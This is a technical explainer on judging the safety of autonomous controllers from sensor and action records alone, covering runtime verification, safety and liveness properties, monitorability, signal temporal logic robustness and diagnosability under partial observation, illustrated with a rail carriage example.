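# Checking the safety of autonomous controllers from sensor and action data alone

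## What sensor and action data are, and what is asked of them

An autonomous controller is a program that reads sensors and issues actions with no person in between. Examples include the program in a digital thermostat, the neural network that steers a warehouse robot, and a language-model agent that runs commands on a server. Checking such a controller from sensor and action data alone means judging its safety from a time-stamped record of the readings it received and the actions it issued. The checker does not look at the controller's weights, memory or plans.

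K. Takahashi calls this restriction "observable-only" in self-published preprints that have not been peer reviewed, including *Floor-Specified No-Meta Autonomy* (2026). The ideas behind it come from the older fields of runtime verification, which checks programs as they run, and control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback.

### The control loop

Engineers call the thing that the controller acts on, together with its surroundings, the plant. At every moment the plant is in some condition, its state, written $x$. For a moving object the state holds position and speed; for a boiler it might hold temperature and pressure. The controller's action $u$ changes the state, and the sensors turn the state into readings $y$:

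$$x' = f(x, u), \qquad y = h(x) + \text{error}$$

The first equation gives the rate at which the state changes, $x'$, as a function of the present state and action. The second gives the reading $y$ as a function of the state, with measurement error. The controller then computes the next action $u$ from $y$, and that action changes $x$ and therefore the next reading. A control textbook from Pearson reserves the term "closed-loop control" for systems like this one, where the controller measures the output it is trying to control. A sprinkler on a timer is open-loop because it runs without measuring whether the lawn is already wet.

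Computers work in discrete time steps, so the first equation often appears as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to judge robot driving programs by their behaviour. Its model has no second equation. The controller receives $x$ itself, and the trace being checked is a sequence of states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. This causes little difficulty in a racing game, one of the paper's two test settings, because a simulator can report exactly where the kart is. On a real road or railway, the checker does not have $x$ and must work from $y$ and $u$.

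Safety rules are mostly about $x$. *Do not cross the fence* is about where a machine is, and the same motor command can be harmless a metre from the fence and disastrous five centimetres from it. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) therefore finds it inadequate to test a neural network's robustness in isolation for such systems, because the network's inputs and outputs are part of a loop and the rule applies to the whole loop.

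Take a carriage on a straight rail, with a controller that commands its acceleration. These are its numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass | 10 kg |
| Position of the fence | 2.00 m |
| Error of a position reading | at most 0.02 m |
| Error of a speed reading | at most 0.05 m/s |
| Time between readings | 0.01 s |
| Acceleration | at most 5 m/s² |
| Guaranteed braking | 5 m/s² |
| Contact sensing | a force sensor at the front |

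The state consists of position $p$ and speed $v$, and the equations of motion are $p' = v$ and $v' = u$. One line of the record might give time 3.41 s, position 1.23 m, speed 0.80 m/s, front force 0 N, and commanded acceleration 2.0 m/s². A checker can conclude from that line that the carriage's true position was between 1.21 m and 1.25 m and its true speed was between 0.75 and 0.85 m/s. A hundred such lines arrive every second, so a carriage moving at 2 m/s travels 0.02 m between consecutive lines, which equals the largest position error.

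### Internal state and hidden state

Control engineers often call $x$ the "internal state" of a system, because an outsider knows it only through the sensors. People who study neural networks use the same term for what goes on inside the network. In this report, *internal state* means the controller's weights, memory, beliefs and plans. *Hidden state* means any part of the plant's condition that the sensors do not show, such as a worn brake pad or a person standing behind the fence.

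An observable-only check does not use the controller's internal state, even when that state is available. But the checker has to recover as much of the plant's hidden state as the readings allow, because the fence rule concerns the true position.

Control theorists have long studied how much can be inferred about a system from such data. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems*, asks whether the state $x$ can be computed from the output $y$ and the input $u$. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a system observable if its inputs and outputs uniquely determine its initial state. Their example is a particle that swings back and forth while a sensor measures only its position. A single reading gives no information about the particle's speed, but two normally determine it, because the equation of motion allows only one speed that carries the particle from the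 first position to the second.

The exception is when the time between readings is a whole multiple of half the period of the swing. The particle is then always read at either its first position or the mirror image of it, whatever its speed, so more readings at that spacing will never reveal the speed. A checker can therefore sometimes infer a quantity that no sensor measures, but a longer record may not help if it is of the wrong kind. Any such inference uses $f$, so the checker must know something about how the plant moves.

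Records of discrete events have a simpler kind of gap. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), each step of a run is the set of facts that hold at that step, and an observer sees only the facts on a fixed list. Suppose that $p$ and $r$ are on the list but $e$, "an error occurred", is not. The observer then sees the run $\{p\}\{p,e\}\{r\}$ as $\{p\}\{p\}\{r\}$, so the record of the second step has no trace of the error.

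Cameras make it harder to separate what is outside the controller from what is inside it. Checking a rule about positions and speeds requires software that extracts them from images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules over embeddings instead, the lists of numbers by which a trained network represents its input. A checker that computes its own embeddings from recorded images stays outside the controller, but its verdicts then depend on a second learned model. The paper also acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a rule has to draw. The carriage is easier to check because its sensor readings and the fence rule are both in metres.

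### Audit, prediction and verification

Checking whether a controller is safe can mean any of three things. Auditing means checking whether this run kept the rule, prediction means judging whether this run will continue to keep it, and verification means determining whether all possible runs keep it.

The answers can differ on the same evidence. Suppose that the latest line of the carriage's record gives a position of 1.90 m and a speed of 2.0 m/s towards the fence, and that every earlier position was lower. The audit finds no violation, since the true position is at most 1.92 m. The prediction is bad, because stopping from 2.0 m/s with the guaranteed braking takes $v^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 0.4$ m and only about 0.1 m of rail remains. Verification asks whether the controller can ever get the carriage into such a situation, from any start and with any disturbance. One bad run shows that it can, but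 many good runs do not by themselves rule it out.

Each question also requires different knowledge. The audit needs only the readings and their error bounds. Prediction also needs $f$, which here means the limits on acceleration and braking. Verification needs either a description of every run that the controller and its surroundings could produce together, or a device that keeps the controller within known limits.

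Bollig formally distinguishes the first of these from the last. Model checking, a standard verification method, checks whether a model $\mathcal{S}$ of the system satisfies a rule $\varphi$, written $\mathcal{S} \models \varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds on every infinite execution of $\mathcal{S}$. A monitor, a program that reads the record as it grows, checks the rule on the one execution in progress, using the finite part it has read so far. A model that allows for unknown surroundings usually includes executions that could never occur in reality, and model checking raises a false alarm if one of them breaks the rule. Monitoring the real execution avoids such false alarms but doesn't show whether other executions would follow the rule.

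Other papers use the word "verification" more loosely. In *ROVER*, for example, a regulator collects several runs and computes a robustness value for each run and each rule. The value is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin. For the rule that the carriage stays below 2.00 m, the robustness is the smallest value of $2.00 - p$ during the run. A run that peaked at 1.90 m scores 0.10, and one that peaked at 2.03 m scores −0.03. The regulator then adds up the scores across runs and also picks out the worst, and the designer uses the results to retrain the controller.

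Sakano and colleagues tried this on six rules, with 100 runs of the first controller in the racing game. Retraining raised the rate at which runs satisfied the rules by an average of 43.8%, but the worst run improved for only three of the six rules. In the terms used above, this is a useful audit of a sample, but it does not show what the controller does in runs outside that sample. They acknowledge that the paper does not deal with coverage or rare events. If a failure occurs once in ten thousand runs, a hundred independent runs have about a 99% chance of missing it.

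Falsification narrows the gap somewhat by searching for a run that breaks the rule instead of drawing runs at random. Finding one disproves the claim about all runs. If the search finds none, the claim is still unproven, though one may reasonably trust it more if the search was thorough.

Even when a property has been proved for all runs, the other two questions can still be hard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some verified properties cannot be checked directly at runtime, and that even where a monitor is possible, someone has to compare it with the property it came from. Whether a rule can be checked at runtime depends largely on its form, in particular on whether it forbids something bad (safety) or requires something good to happen eventually (liveness).

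### How much the checker knows

Engineers classify checks by access as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they don't all define these terms the same way. Bollig classifies by the model of the whole system. A white-box model matches the implementation accurately, while a gray-box model deliberately leaves things out, for instance by allowing the surroundings to do any of several things. A black-box system has no reliable model, so only its executions can be examined. Sakano and colleagues apply the terms to the controller, which is white-box if its internal model can be analyzed and black-box if only its inputs and outputs are visible.

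The difference matters because an observable-only check can treat the controller as a black box while using detailed knowledge of the plant. The carriage's checker uses known error bounds and a known brake, but assumes only that the controller will command some acceleration within the limits. In Bollig's terms, this is a gray-box model that leaves the controller's choices open, among other things. Without knowledge of the plant, the checker could still audit the fence rule, but it would have no basis for predicting anything. The term "black-box safety check" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the controller, the plant or both are treated as unknown.

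Evaluators often have to rely on sensor and action data alone, even though looking inside the controller would give more information. A supplier may keep its software secret. A learned controller may be fully open and still be hard to analyze, because, as Sakano and colleagues point out, the usual white-box methods are difficult to apply to controllers of such size and complexity. Outside auditors routinely work under this restriction. *ROVER* is modeled on real-world certification, with a regulator who writes the rules and sees the runs, and a designer who alone can access and change the controller.

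Checking from data alone is also useful to people with full access to the controller, because controllers change, sometimes weekly, and a proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) addresses this problem with a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Engineers first prove that a whole range of control decisions, the control envelope, is safe. A technique called ModelPlex then derives from the envelope a formula $\psi$ about the values just before and just after each decision. In a small example with position $p$ and control cycle $T$, the formula requires that the controller leave the position unchanged, $p^+ = p$, and choose a velocity $v^+$ such that $p + Tv^+ > 0$. The vehicle will then still be on the safe side of zero at the next decision.

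The formula $\psi$ does not depend on how the controller computed $v^+$. The same test applies to a neural network, a hand-written rule or a later replacement, and the original proof applies as long as the values pass. But the proof does depend on the plant. If the carriage's brake wears until it delivers 4 m/s² instead of 5, a formula derived for the stronger brake can hold at every step while the carriage runs through the fence.

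## What a finite record can prove or refute

Many safety rules apply to runs that may continue indefinitely, so a finite record may not settle whether a rule holds. Suppose a rule requires the force on a robot to stay below 50 N at all times. The force sensor may have read less than 50 N for an hour, but the robot could still break the rule in the next second. How much a finite record can settle depends on the form of the rule, even when the sensors show everything the rule mentions. We assume for now that they do and that no relevant part of the plant is hidden.

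### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. It represents a run as an infinite sequence of states, and extends a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. A property is a set of runs, those that obey a given rule. Let $S^\omega$ be the set of all infinite sequences of states, $S^*$ the set of all finite ones, and $\sigma_i$ the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$.

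A property $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

For example, if a run breaks the force limit, there is a first moment at which the force reaches 50 N, and nothing that happens afterwards changes that.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning still has some continuation that keeps the rule:

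$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\;\, \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

No finite record can refute the claim "the robot docks at some time", because a robot that has gone a week without docking may still dock in the next minute.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the robot holds its load until it docks", where the rule also requires the robot to dock eventually. A robot that drops the load early breaks the rule, and nothing it does later can undo that, so the rule isn't a liveness property. A robot that holds the load forever without docking also breaks the rule, but at no particular moment, so the rule isn't a safety property. It is the conjunction of a safety property, "the robot never lets go before docking", and a liveness property, "the robot eventually docks".

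Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits in this way. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$. A run is in $\bar P$ exactly when each of its finite beginnings can be continued into a run in $P$. Let $L$ contain every run except those that are in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The runs in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are then exactly the runs in $P$, so we only need to show that $L$ is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning $\alpha$ would have no continuation in $L$, and every run starting with $\alpha$ would be in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Removing those runs from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller set that still contains $P$. This set would also be a safety property, because "the run does not start with $\alpha$" is a safety property and the intersection of two safety properties is one too. That contradicts the definition of $\bar P$ as the smallest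 safety property containing $P$.

### Three verdicts

A checker that reads a growing record needs a third answer besides yes and no. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call a rule *satisfied* if every continuation of the record keeps it, *violated* if none does, and *unknown* otherwise. They argue that using only two verdicts would mislead. For example, a rule might require that nothing bad happen before a program has called its start-up function. If the program has made the call and nothing bad came before it, the rule holds whatever happens later, but if neither the call nor anything bad has happened yet, the rule could still fail. A checker with only two answers would have to get one of these cases wrong.

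Their rules are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They show how to turn any such formula into a machine that gives each verdict at the earliest possible moment. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" never changes. For almost all the LTL formulas in a standard collection of specification patterns, the machine had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

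Four requirements on a robot show how much the form of a rule matters:

| Requirement | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The force always stays below 50 N | Yes, with one moment at 50 N or more | No |
| The robot docks at some time | No | Yes, with one docking |
| The robot docks again and again forever | No | No |
| The robot docks within 60 seconds | Yes, if 60 seconds pass without a docking | Yes, with a docking in time |

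Computer scientists call "the robot docks at some time" a co-safety property, because every run that satisfies it has a finite initial part that proves it. A finite record can neither prove nor refute "the robot docks again and again forever", because a robot that has docked a hundred times might never dock again, and one that has not docked for a year might dock every hour from tomorrow.

Seeing the same values twice in a record does not prove that a system is in a loop. A deterministic system that returns to an earlier state must repeat the same loop forever, and verification methods that work on a complete model do use such loops. Bauer and colleagues explain that monitors can't, because the observed states usually contain only some of the system's variables, and the others may have changed. An observable-only checker always has this problem, even with perfect sensors on the plant, because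 its record never includes the controller's memory.

If a rule has a deadline, a finite record can refute it. "Docks within 60 seconds" is a safety property because a run that hasn't docked after 60 seconds has permanently broken the rule. It is also a co-safety property. Similarly, "never goes more than an hour without docking" is a safety property that can replace "docks again and again forever". But adding a deadline makes a rule stricter, so someone has to decide how long to allow. A robot that docks after 61 seconds breaks the 60-second rule even though it meets the original requirement to dock eventually.

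### When a verdict is still possible

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed the usual test of whether a property is worth monitoring. As restated in *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021), a property is monitorable after a finite record $\sigma$ if some finite continuation $u$ would allow a final verdict on $\sigma u$. It is monitorable without qualification if this holds for every $\sigma$.

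All safety and co-safety properties pass this test when the observer sees everything. Some rules that are neither also pass, although monitors are commonly believed to be useful only for safety. Bollig gives an example of the form "eventually $p$, or always $r$", where $p$ could mean that the robot docks and $r$ that its warning lamp is on. No finite record can refute this rule, because the robot may still dock. A lamp that has been on so far doesn't confirm the rule, because it may still go off. But docking at any time would confirm it, so a verdict always remains possible.

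The force limit is monitorable because a violation could always come next. If the robot never exceeds the limit, the monitor's verdict stays "unknown" forever, so calling a property monitorable does not mean that a monitor will eventually certify it.

Some rules are monitorable after certain records but not after others. In an example from Ferrando and Cardoso, a run may begin with either of two events. After one, the rule requires something to happen at some later time, which a record can confirm. After the other, it requires something to happen again and again forever, so no continuation of the record can prove or refute the rule. Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitors that detect when a verdict has become impossible and shut down, which frees memory and computing power on a machine with little of either. Their test case is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

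Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, show which part of any rule can be checked from a finite record. A monitor for $\bar P$, the smallest safety property that contains $P$, gives the verdict "violated" on exactly the same records as a monitor for $P$ itself. Likewise, a monitor for the largest co-safety property inside $P$ gives the verdict "satisfied" on exactly the same records as a monitor for $P$. If $P$ is "the carriage stays behind the fence and docks again and again forever", then $\bar P$ is "the carriage stays behind the fence". A checker can therefore ignore the docking and still catch every violation that a finite record could reveal.

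Other ways of splitting a rule can make its violations impossible to detect from a finite record. Alpern and Schneider also prove that if there are at least two states, $a$ and $b$, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. These are "$P$ holds, or the run ends with $a$ repeated forever" and "$P$ holds, or the run ends with $b$ repeated forever". No finite record can refute either one, even if $P$ is the force limit. A checker that monitored the two properties separately would therefore raise no alarm at a reading of 200 N.

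So far, any continuation of a record has counted as possible. A checker can use assumptions about the plant to rule out some continuations, and Bollig's definition of monitorability allows for this. Suppose that the carriage's dock has a latch that never reopens. Once the record shows the carriage latched in, no possible continuation takes it across the fence, and the verdict on "the carriage never crosses the fence" changes from "unknown" to "satisfied". The new verdict depends on the assumption about the latch, and is wrong if the latch can break.

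### Rules that compare several runs

No single run can break the rule that a controller's action does not depend on who is present. Checking the rule requires comparing runs, such as one with Anna in the room and one with Ben there instead.

Computer scientists call such a rule a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, because the rule applies to the whole collection of runs that a system can produce rather than to each run separately.

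In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) study monitors that receive several runs. One of their rules requires every two runs to agree on when a certain event occurs. Two runs that disagree refute this rule, but no number of agreeing runs can confirm it, because the monitor never knows whether it has seen every run the system can produce. The rule about Anna and Ben can take the same form: two runs must have the same actions as long as their readings have been the same apart from the person's identity. A tester can refute it by changing only the identity and getting a different action.

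That version is too strict for a controller that chooses partly at random, because it may act differently in two runs with Anna in both. A weaker version requires that for every run with one person there is a possible run with the other, with the same actions and otherwise the same readings. Unfortunately, a monitor can neither confirm nor refute this. Stucki and colleagues prove it for a large class of rules of the form

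$$\forall \pi\, \exists \pi' :\; \text{always } F(\pi, \pi')$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are runs, and $F$ is a condition that compares them moment by moment. A rule of this form is non-monitorable exactly when $F$ has two properties. First, some momentary situation does not satisfy $F$ when paired with itself, so a run cannot always serve as its own partner. Second, every momentary situation satisfies $F$ when paired with some situation, possibly itself, so one run alone can never break the rule. In the weaker rule about Anna and Ben, $F$ has both properties. No finite set of records can show whether the rule holds, because the system may be able to produce every conceivable run, including all the partners, or it may lack a partner for one of the runs.

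Knowing what the system can produce sometimes helps. Stucki and colleagues demonstrate this on a privacy rule called distributed data minimality, under which a program may collect only inputs that matter: for any two different values of one input, there must be some choice of the other inputs for which the program's outputs differ. A program that receives $x$ and $y$ and returns $x$ breaks the rule because it never uses $y$. Observing the runs $(1,1) \to 1$ and $(1,2) \to 1$ doesn't prove this, since $y$ might matter for some other $x$. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite set of runs would prove it.

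Their gray-box monitor takes the two values of $y$ from the observed runs and passes them to an analyzer that examines the program's code. If the analyzer proves that no $x$ makes the outputs for these two values differ, the verdict is "violated". If it can't decide, the verdict remains "unknown". But when a program with infinitely many inputs does need all its data, no finite set of runs can confirm this, even with perfect knowledge of which runs the program can produce.

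An observable-only checker can't use this method on a controller, because the extra knowledge comes from the controller's code. The checker can still use knowledge of the plant, but this mainly helps it determine which readings can occur, not whether the controller would respond to them in the same way for Ben as for Anna.

### "It would have stopped"

Suppose the carriage has a sensor that detects people on the rail, and nobody appeared during the run. The operator claims that the carriage would have stopped if someone had. The record neither confirms nor refutes this claim, because a controller that brakes for people and one that ignores them could have produced the same record. The run did satisfy the ordinary safety property "whenever a person appears, the carriage stops within one second", but only because nobody appeared.

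The readings and the guaranteed brake do show that the carriage *could* have stopped within about 7 cm of the point where braking began. At 3.41 s, its true speed was at most 0.85 m/s, and from that speed the brake stops it in $0.85^2/(2 \cdot 5) \approx 0.07$ m. Whether it *would* have stopped depends on what the controller does in runs that did not happen.

Several runs can sometimes refute a claim that no single run can. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) work out when this is possible, and derive from the form of a property how many runs a monitor needs. One of their examples is a server that, at the start, must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection. No single run can refute this property, since a run begins with only one event. Two runs of the same server can refute it if one begins with a query and the other with a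 closing.

Choices later in a run are harder to compare. Suppose that after a query, a server must not be able both to answer and to allocate more memory. The runs "query, answer" and "query, allocate" together refute this rule only if the query left the server in the same state both times. Achilleos and colleagues therefore specify for the monitor which events are deterministic, meaning that they always lead from equivalent states to equivalent states.

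The carriage's operator faces the same difficulty. A tester could repeat the first 3.41 seconds exactly and then push a dummy onto the rail. If the carriage drives on, that is a violation in the test run. The violation refutes the claim about the original run only if the same readings always put the controller in the same internal state and the dummy produces the readings a person would have produced. A controller that draws random numbers or remembers earlier runs may not meet the first condition.

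### Continuous signals and robustness

The definitions above treat a run as a list of separate states, whereas the position of a carriage changes continuously. Bauer and colleagues set continuous signals aside as an intrinsically different problem. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced a notation for them, signal temporal logic. Its formulas compare signals with numbers and attach time intervals to "always", written $G$, and "eventually", written $F$. If the carriage's dock begins at 1.80 m, one might require that

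$$\varphi = G_{[0,60]}(p < 2.00) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,60]}(p > 1.80)$$

This means that during the first 60 seconds the carriage always stays below 2.00 m and at some moment gets beyond 1.80 m.

The robustness value that Sakano and colleagues used to score runs also works for combined formulas like this one. At each moment, the margin is still $2.00 - p$ for the fence comparison, and it is $p - 1.80$ for the docking comparison. "Always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

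For a run whose highest position is $m$, the robustness of $\varphi$ is therefore the smaller of $2.00 - m$ and $m - 1.80$. A run that peaks at 1.70 m scores −0.10 because it never reaches the dock. A peak at 1.85 m scores 0.05, and a peak at 1.98 m scores 0.02. A peak at 1.90 m gets the highest possible score, 0.10, because a lower peak would be closer to missing the dock and a higher one would be closer to the fence.

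During the run, each of these values can move in only one direction. If the highest position in the first 30 seconds is 1.90 m, the value of the "always" part is at most 0.10 and can only fall, while that of the "eventually" part is at least 0.10 and can only rise. The record has confirmed the docking, but the fence rule cannot be confirmed until the 60 seconds are over. This is the same division between refutable and confirmable rules as before, with a margin added.

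The margin measures how much error a verdict can tolerate. If every position is off by at most 0.02 m, the robustness is also off by at most 0.02, because taking the smallest or largest of several values never magnifies an error. A robustness above 0.02 therefore means the rule held at every measured moment, one below −0.02 means it failed, and anything in between leaves the verdict unknown.

But the score is a limited measure of danger. It depends only on the worst moment, so a carriage that reaches 1.98 m once gets the same score as one that stays there for half a minute. Scores also become hard to interpret when a rule combines different units. If $\varphi$ included a speed limit joined by "and", the score would be the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second, so it would depend on how the engineer had scaled the two.

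### Between two samples

The carriage's record contains a hundred positions a second and nothing about the moments between them. Without further assumptions, the carriage could have made any excursion between samples. To rule excursions out, a checker needs a limit on how fast the position can change, and that limit has to come from knowledge of the plant.

Suppose that a signal changes by at most $L$ per second, and that it has the values $a$ and $b$ at two neighboring samples $\Delta t$ apart. At a time $t$ after the first sample, it can be no higher than $a + Lt$, because it started from $a$. It can also be no higher than $b + L(\Delta t - t)$, because it still has to get back to $b$. These two limits meet at the height

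$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{L\,\Delta t}{2} \;\le\; \max(a,b) + \frac{L\,\Delta t}{2}$$

The signal can therefore exceed the higher of the two values by at most $L\,\Delta t/2$. For a carriage that never moves faster than 1.5 m/s and is sampled every 0.01 s, this bound is 7.5 mm. Contact forces can change much faster relative to their limits, so their peaks between samples are a more serious problem.

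In a close case, the verdict can depend on how far the carriage could move between samples. Suppose the highest position reading in a run is 1.975 m, more than 2 cm short of the fence. Allowing for sensor error, the carriage was at most at 1.995 m at each sample, so it was behind the fence at those moments. Between two samples, it could have moved another 7.5 mm to 2.0025 m, which is past the fence. The verdict on the continuous run is therefore "unknown".

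The 7.5 mm bound is pessimistic for this carriage. To go 7.5 mm too far and return by the next sample, the carriage would have to switch instantly from 1.5 m/s forwards to 1.5 m/s backwards. At 5 m/s², that reversal takes 0.6 s. If the acceleration never exceeds $A$ in either direction, the signal can exceed the higher value by at most $A\,\Delta t^2/8$, which here is about 0.06 mm. The carriage then got no further than about 1.9951 m, and the verdict becomes "satisfied". The tighter bound fails if the carriage hits something solid, because a collision can reverse it within milliseconds. The 7.5 mm bound still holds as long as the speed stays within 1.5 m/s.

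## When part of the state is hidden

In the previous section, the sensors showed everything a rule mentions, so only the future of a run was uncertain. When part of the state is hidden, the past is uncertain too. If the carriage's position sensor reads 1.99 m, the true position may be anywhere between 1.97 m and 2.01 m. A carriage that has stopped just short of the fence and one that has just crossed it can both produce this reading, so a checker with only this reading can't distinguish them.

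### Runs with the same record

An observation map turns each run into the record it leaves. For the discrete systems in Bollig's lecture notes, the map keeps only the facts at each step that are on the observer's list. Two runs are indistinguishable up to step $k$ if the map gives the same record for their first $k$ steps.

Let $M$ be the checker's assumptions, meaning the set of runs it treats as possible, and write $w_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ steps of a run $w$. After a record $\rho$ of $k$ steps, the compatible runs are

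$$C(\rho) = \{\, w \in M \;:\; \mathrm{obs}(w_{\le k}) = \rho \,\}$$

As long as there is at least one compatible run, the verdict on a rule $\varphi$ is

$$\begin{cases} \text{violated} & \text{if every run in } C(\rho) \text{ breaks } \varphi \\ \text{satisfied} & \text{if every run in } C(\rho) \text{ keeps } \varphi \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the only safe way to give verdicts. If $C(\rho)$ contains one run that keeps the rule and one that breaks it, the checker receives the same data from both, so either definite verdict would be wrong for one of them. Further lines of the record can only remove runs from $C(\rho)$, so the checker never has to retract a definite verdict while the assumptions hold. The three verdicts of the previous section are the special case in which the map hides nothing and every run is possible.

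If a sensor has an error margin of 0.02 m, a carriage at 1.00 m can produce any reading from 0.98 m to 1.02 m. One run can therefore produce many different records, and it counts as compatible with all of them. Indistinguishability is then no longer transitive. A carriage at 1.03 m can give the same reading as one at 1.00 m or one at 1.06 m, but carriages at 1.00 m and 1.06 m can never give the same reading.

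### Errors that come to light and errors that don't

Bollig compares four small systems in which the observer sees the facts $p$ and $r$ but not $e$, "an error occurred". One can read $p$ as "the main pump is running" and $r$ as "the reserve pump is running". If no error occurs, the main pump runs forever in all four systems. They differ in what happens after an error:

| System | Steps from the error onwards | Delay before the record reveals the error |
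|---|---|---|
| Two-step | $\{p,e\}$, $\{p\}$, then $\{r\}$ forever | 2 steps |
| Silent | $\{p,e\}$, then $\{p\}$ forever | Never revealed |
| Blank-step | $\{e\}$, then $\{p\}$ forever | None |
| Slow | $\{p,e\}$, then $\{p\}$ for any finite time, then $\{r\}$ forever | Finite, but without any limit |

In the two-step system, the reserve pump starts only after an error, so seeing it run proves that an error occurred. In the silent system, a run with an error leaves the same record as a run without one. In the blank-step system, the record shows no pump running at the moment of the error, which never happens otherwise.

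A system is diagnosable if there is a fixed number $D$ such that, $D$ steps after any error, every compatible run contains an error. The two-step system is diagnosable with $D = 2$ and the blank-step system with $D = 0$. The slow system isn't diagnosable in this sense, because for every $D$ there is a run in which the main pump keeps going for more than $D$ steps after the error. It has a weaker guarantee, which Bollig calls unbounded diagnosability. This guarantee is of limited use for safety, since the error may be detected long after it has done damage.

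Diagnosability also determines what an observer can learn from a record that shows no sign of an error. Bollig proves that errors are always detected within $D$ steps if and only if, in an error-free run, the observer can always rule out errors that occurred $D$ or more steps ago. The record would already have revealed an error that old. Ten steps of $p$ in the two-step system therefore prove that no error occurred in the first eight. In the silent system, even a million steps of $p$ don't show whether an error occurred.

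The format of the record also matters. If a logger writes a line only when a pump is running and leaves out the time, the record shows neither the gap in the blank-step system nor the resulting error. The carriage's record preserves such gaps because it has a line every 0.01 s, whether or not anything happens.

Splitting a record between observers can also lose information. In another of Bollig's examples, an error causes one of two signals to appear at the next step, and each of two observers sees a different signal. One of them always learns of the error, but neither can ever rule one out, because the other's signal may have appeared. If they pooled their records, they could always tell whether an error had occurred.

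One can test whether a finite model is diagnosable for a given $D$ by simulating two copies of it side by side, allowing only steps that look the same to the observer. An error must occur in the first copy but not in the second. If the two copies can still look the same for $D$ steps after the error, the model is not diagnosable for that $D$. The search takes polynomial time in the size of the model and in $D$.

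### Whether a verdict remains possible

A monitorable property can stop being monitorable when part of the state is hidden. Like every safety property, "no error ever occurs" is monitorable for an observer who sees $e$. When $e$ is hidden, the property is not monitorable in the silent system, because the verdict is "unknown" after every record. It is still monitorable in the slow system, because the reserve pump could always start at the next step.

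Being monitorable is still a weak guarantee. If some errors in a pump start the reserve and others have no observable effect, a verdict always remains possible, but some errors are never detected.

Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide whether a property is monitorable, given a finite model of the system, a list of what the observer sees and a rule in temporal logic. The algorithm combines the model with the rule and tracks the set of states that the combined model could be in after each record. This set is called the belief support, and shields also use it to choose actions. The possible sets form a finite graph, and the algorithm checks whether every set that can occur can lead to one with a definite verdict. This is difficult because there can be so many sets, about a billion for a combined model with 30 states.

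Real-valued time makes some of these questions harder. An algorithm can still decide whether the observer will detect every error within $D$ seconds. But Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every timed model, whether a hidden event stays hidden in all runs.

A monitor may also need a timer, because time passing without an event can rule out an error. Suppose an error always produces an event within the first second, while a run without an error produces no event for 100 seconds. After one second of silence, the observer can conclude that there was no error. A monitor that updates its verdict only when an event arrives would take another 99 seconds to reach that conclusion.

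### What assumptions buy

The fewer runs a checker treats as possible, the fewer are compatible with its observations, and the more likely those are to all give the same verdict. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for rules with deadlines. It represents assumptions as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and allows observations with uncertain times, such as "this event occurred once between 6 and 7 s".

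One example has two abstract events, which one can read as a cooling valve opening and a part overheating. No sensor detects the overheating. The rule requires the valve to open within the first 10 s and the part not to overheat in the first 20 s. The monitor observes the valve opening at 0 s, once between 6 and 7 s, and once between 15 and 16 s. Without assumptions, the verdict stays "unknown" forever, because the part may have overheated undetected.

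Now assume that the part can't overheat in the first second or within 10 s after the valve opens. Consecutive openings are at most 10 s apart, and the last one prevents overheating until at least 25 s. The monitor can therefore report "satisfied" at 16 s, four seconds before the deadline, even though it never observes whether the part overheats.

Assumptions also require a fourth verdict. If the record contradicts them, no run is compatible with both, so it is trivially true that every compatible run keeps the rule and also that every one breaks it. The monitor then reports "out-of-model", which means that the assumptions are false.

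In the first of three experiments, Cimatti and colleagues used a sequence of ten events, each occurring 50 to 100 time units after the previous one. The rule required the tenth event to occur within 675 units of the first. If the eighth event occurs 470 units after the first, the last two intervals add at most 200 units, so the tenth will occur by 670 and the monitor can already report "satisfied". In 1,000 random runs, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth event 522 times with the assumption about intervals and 33 times without it. All 33 were violations in which the deadline had already passed when the ninth event occurred.

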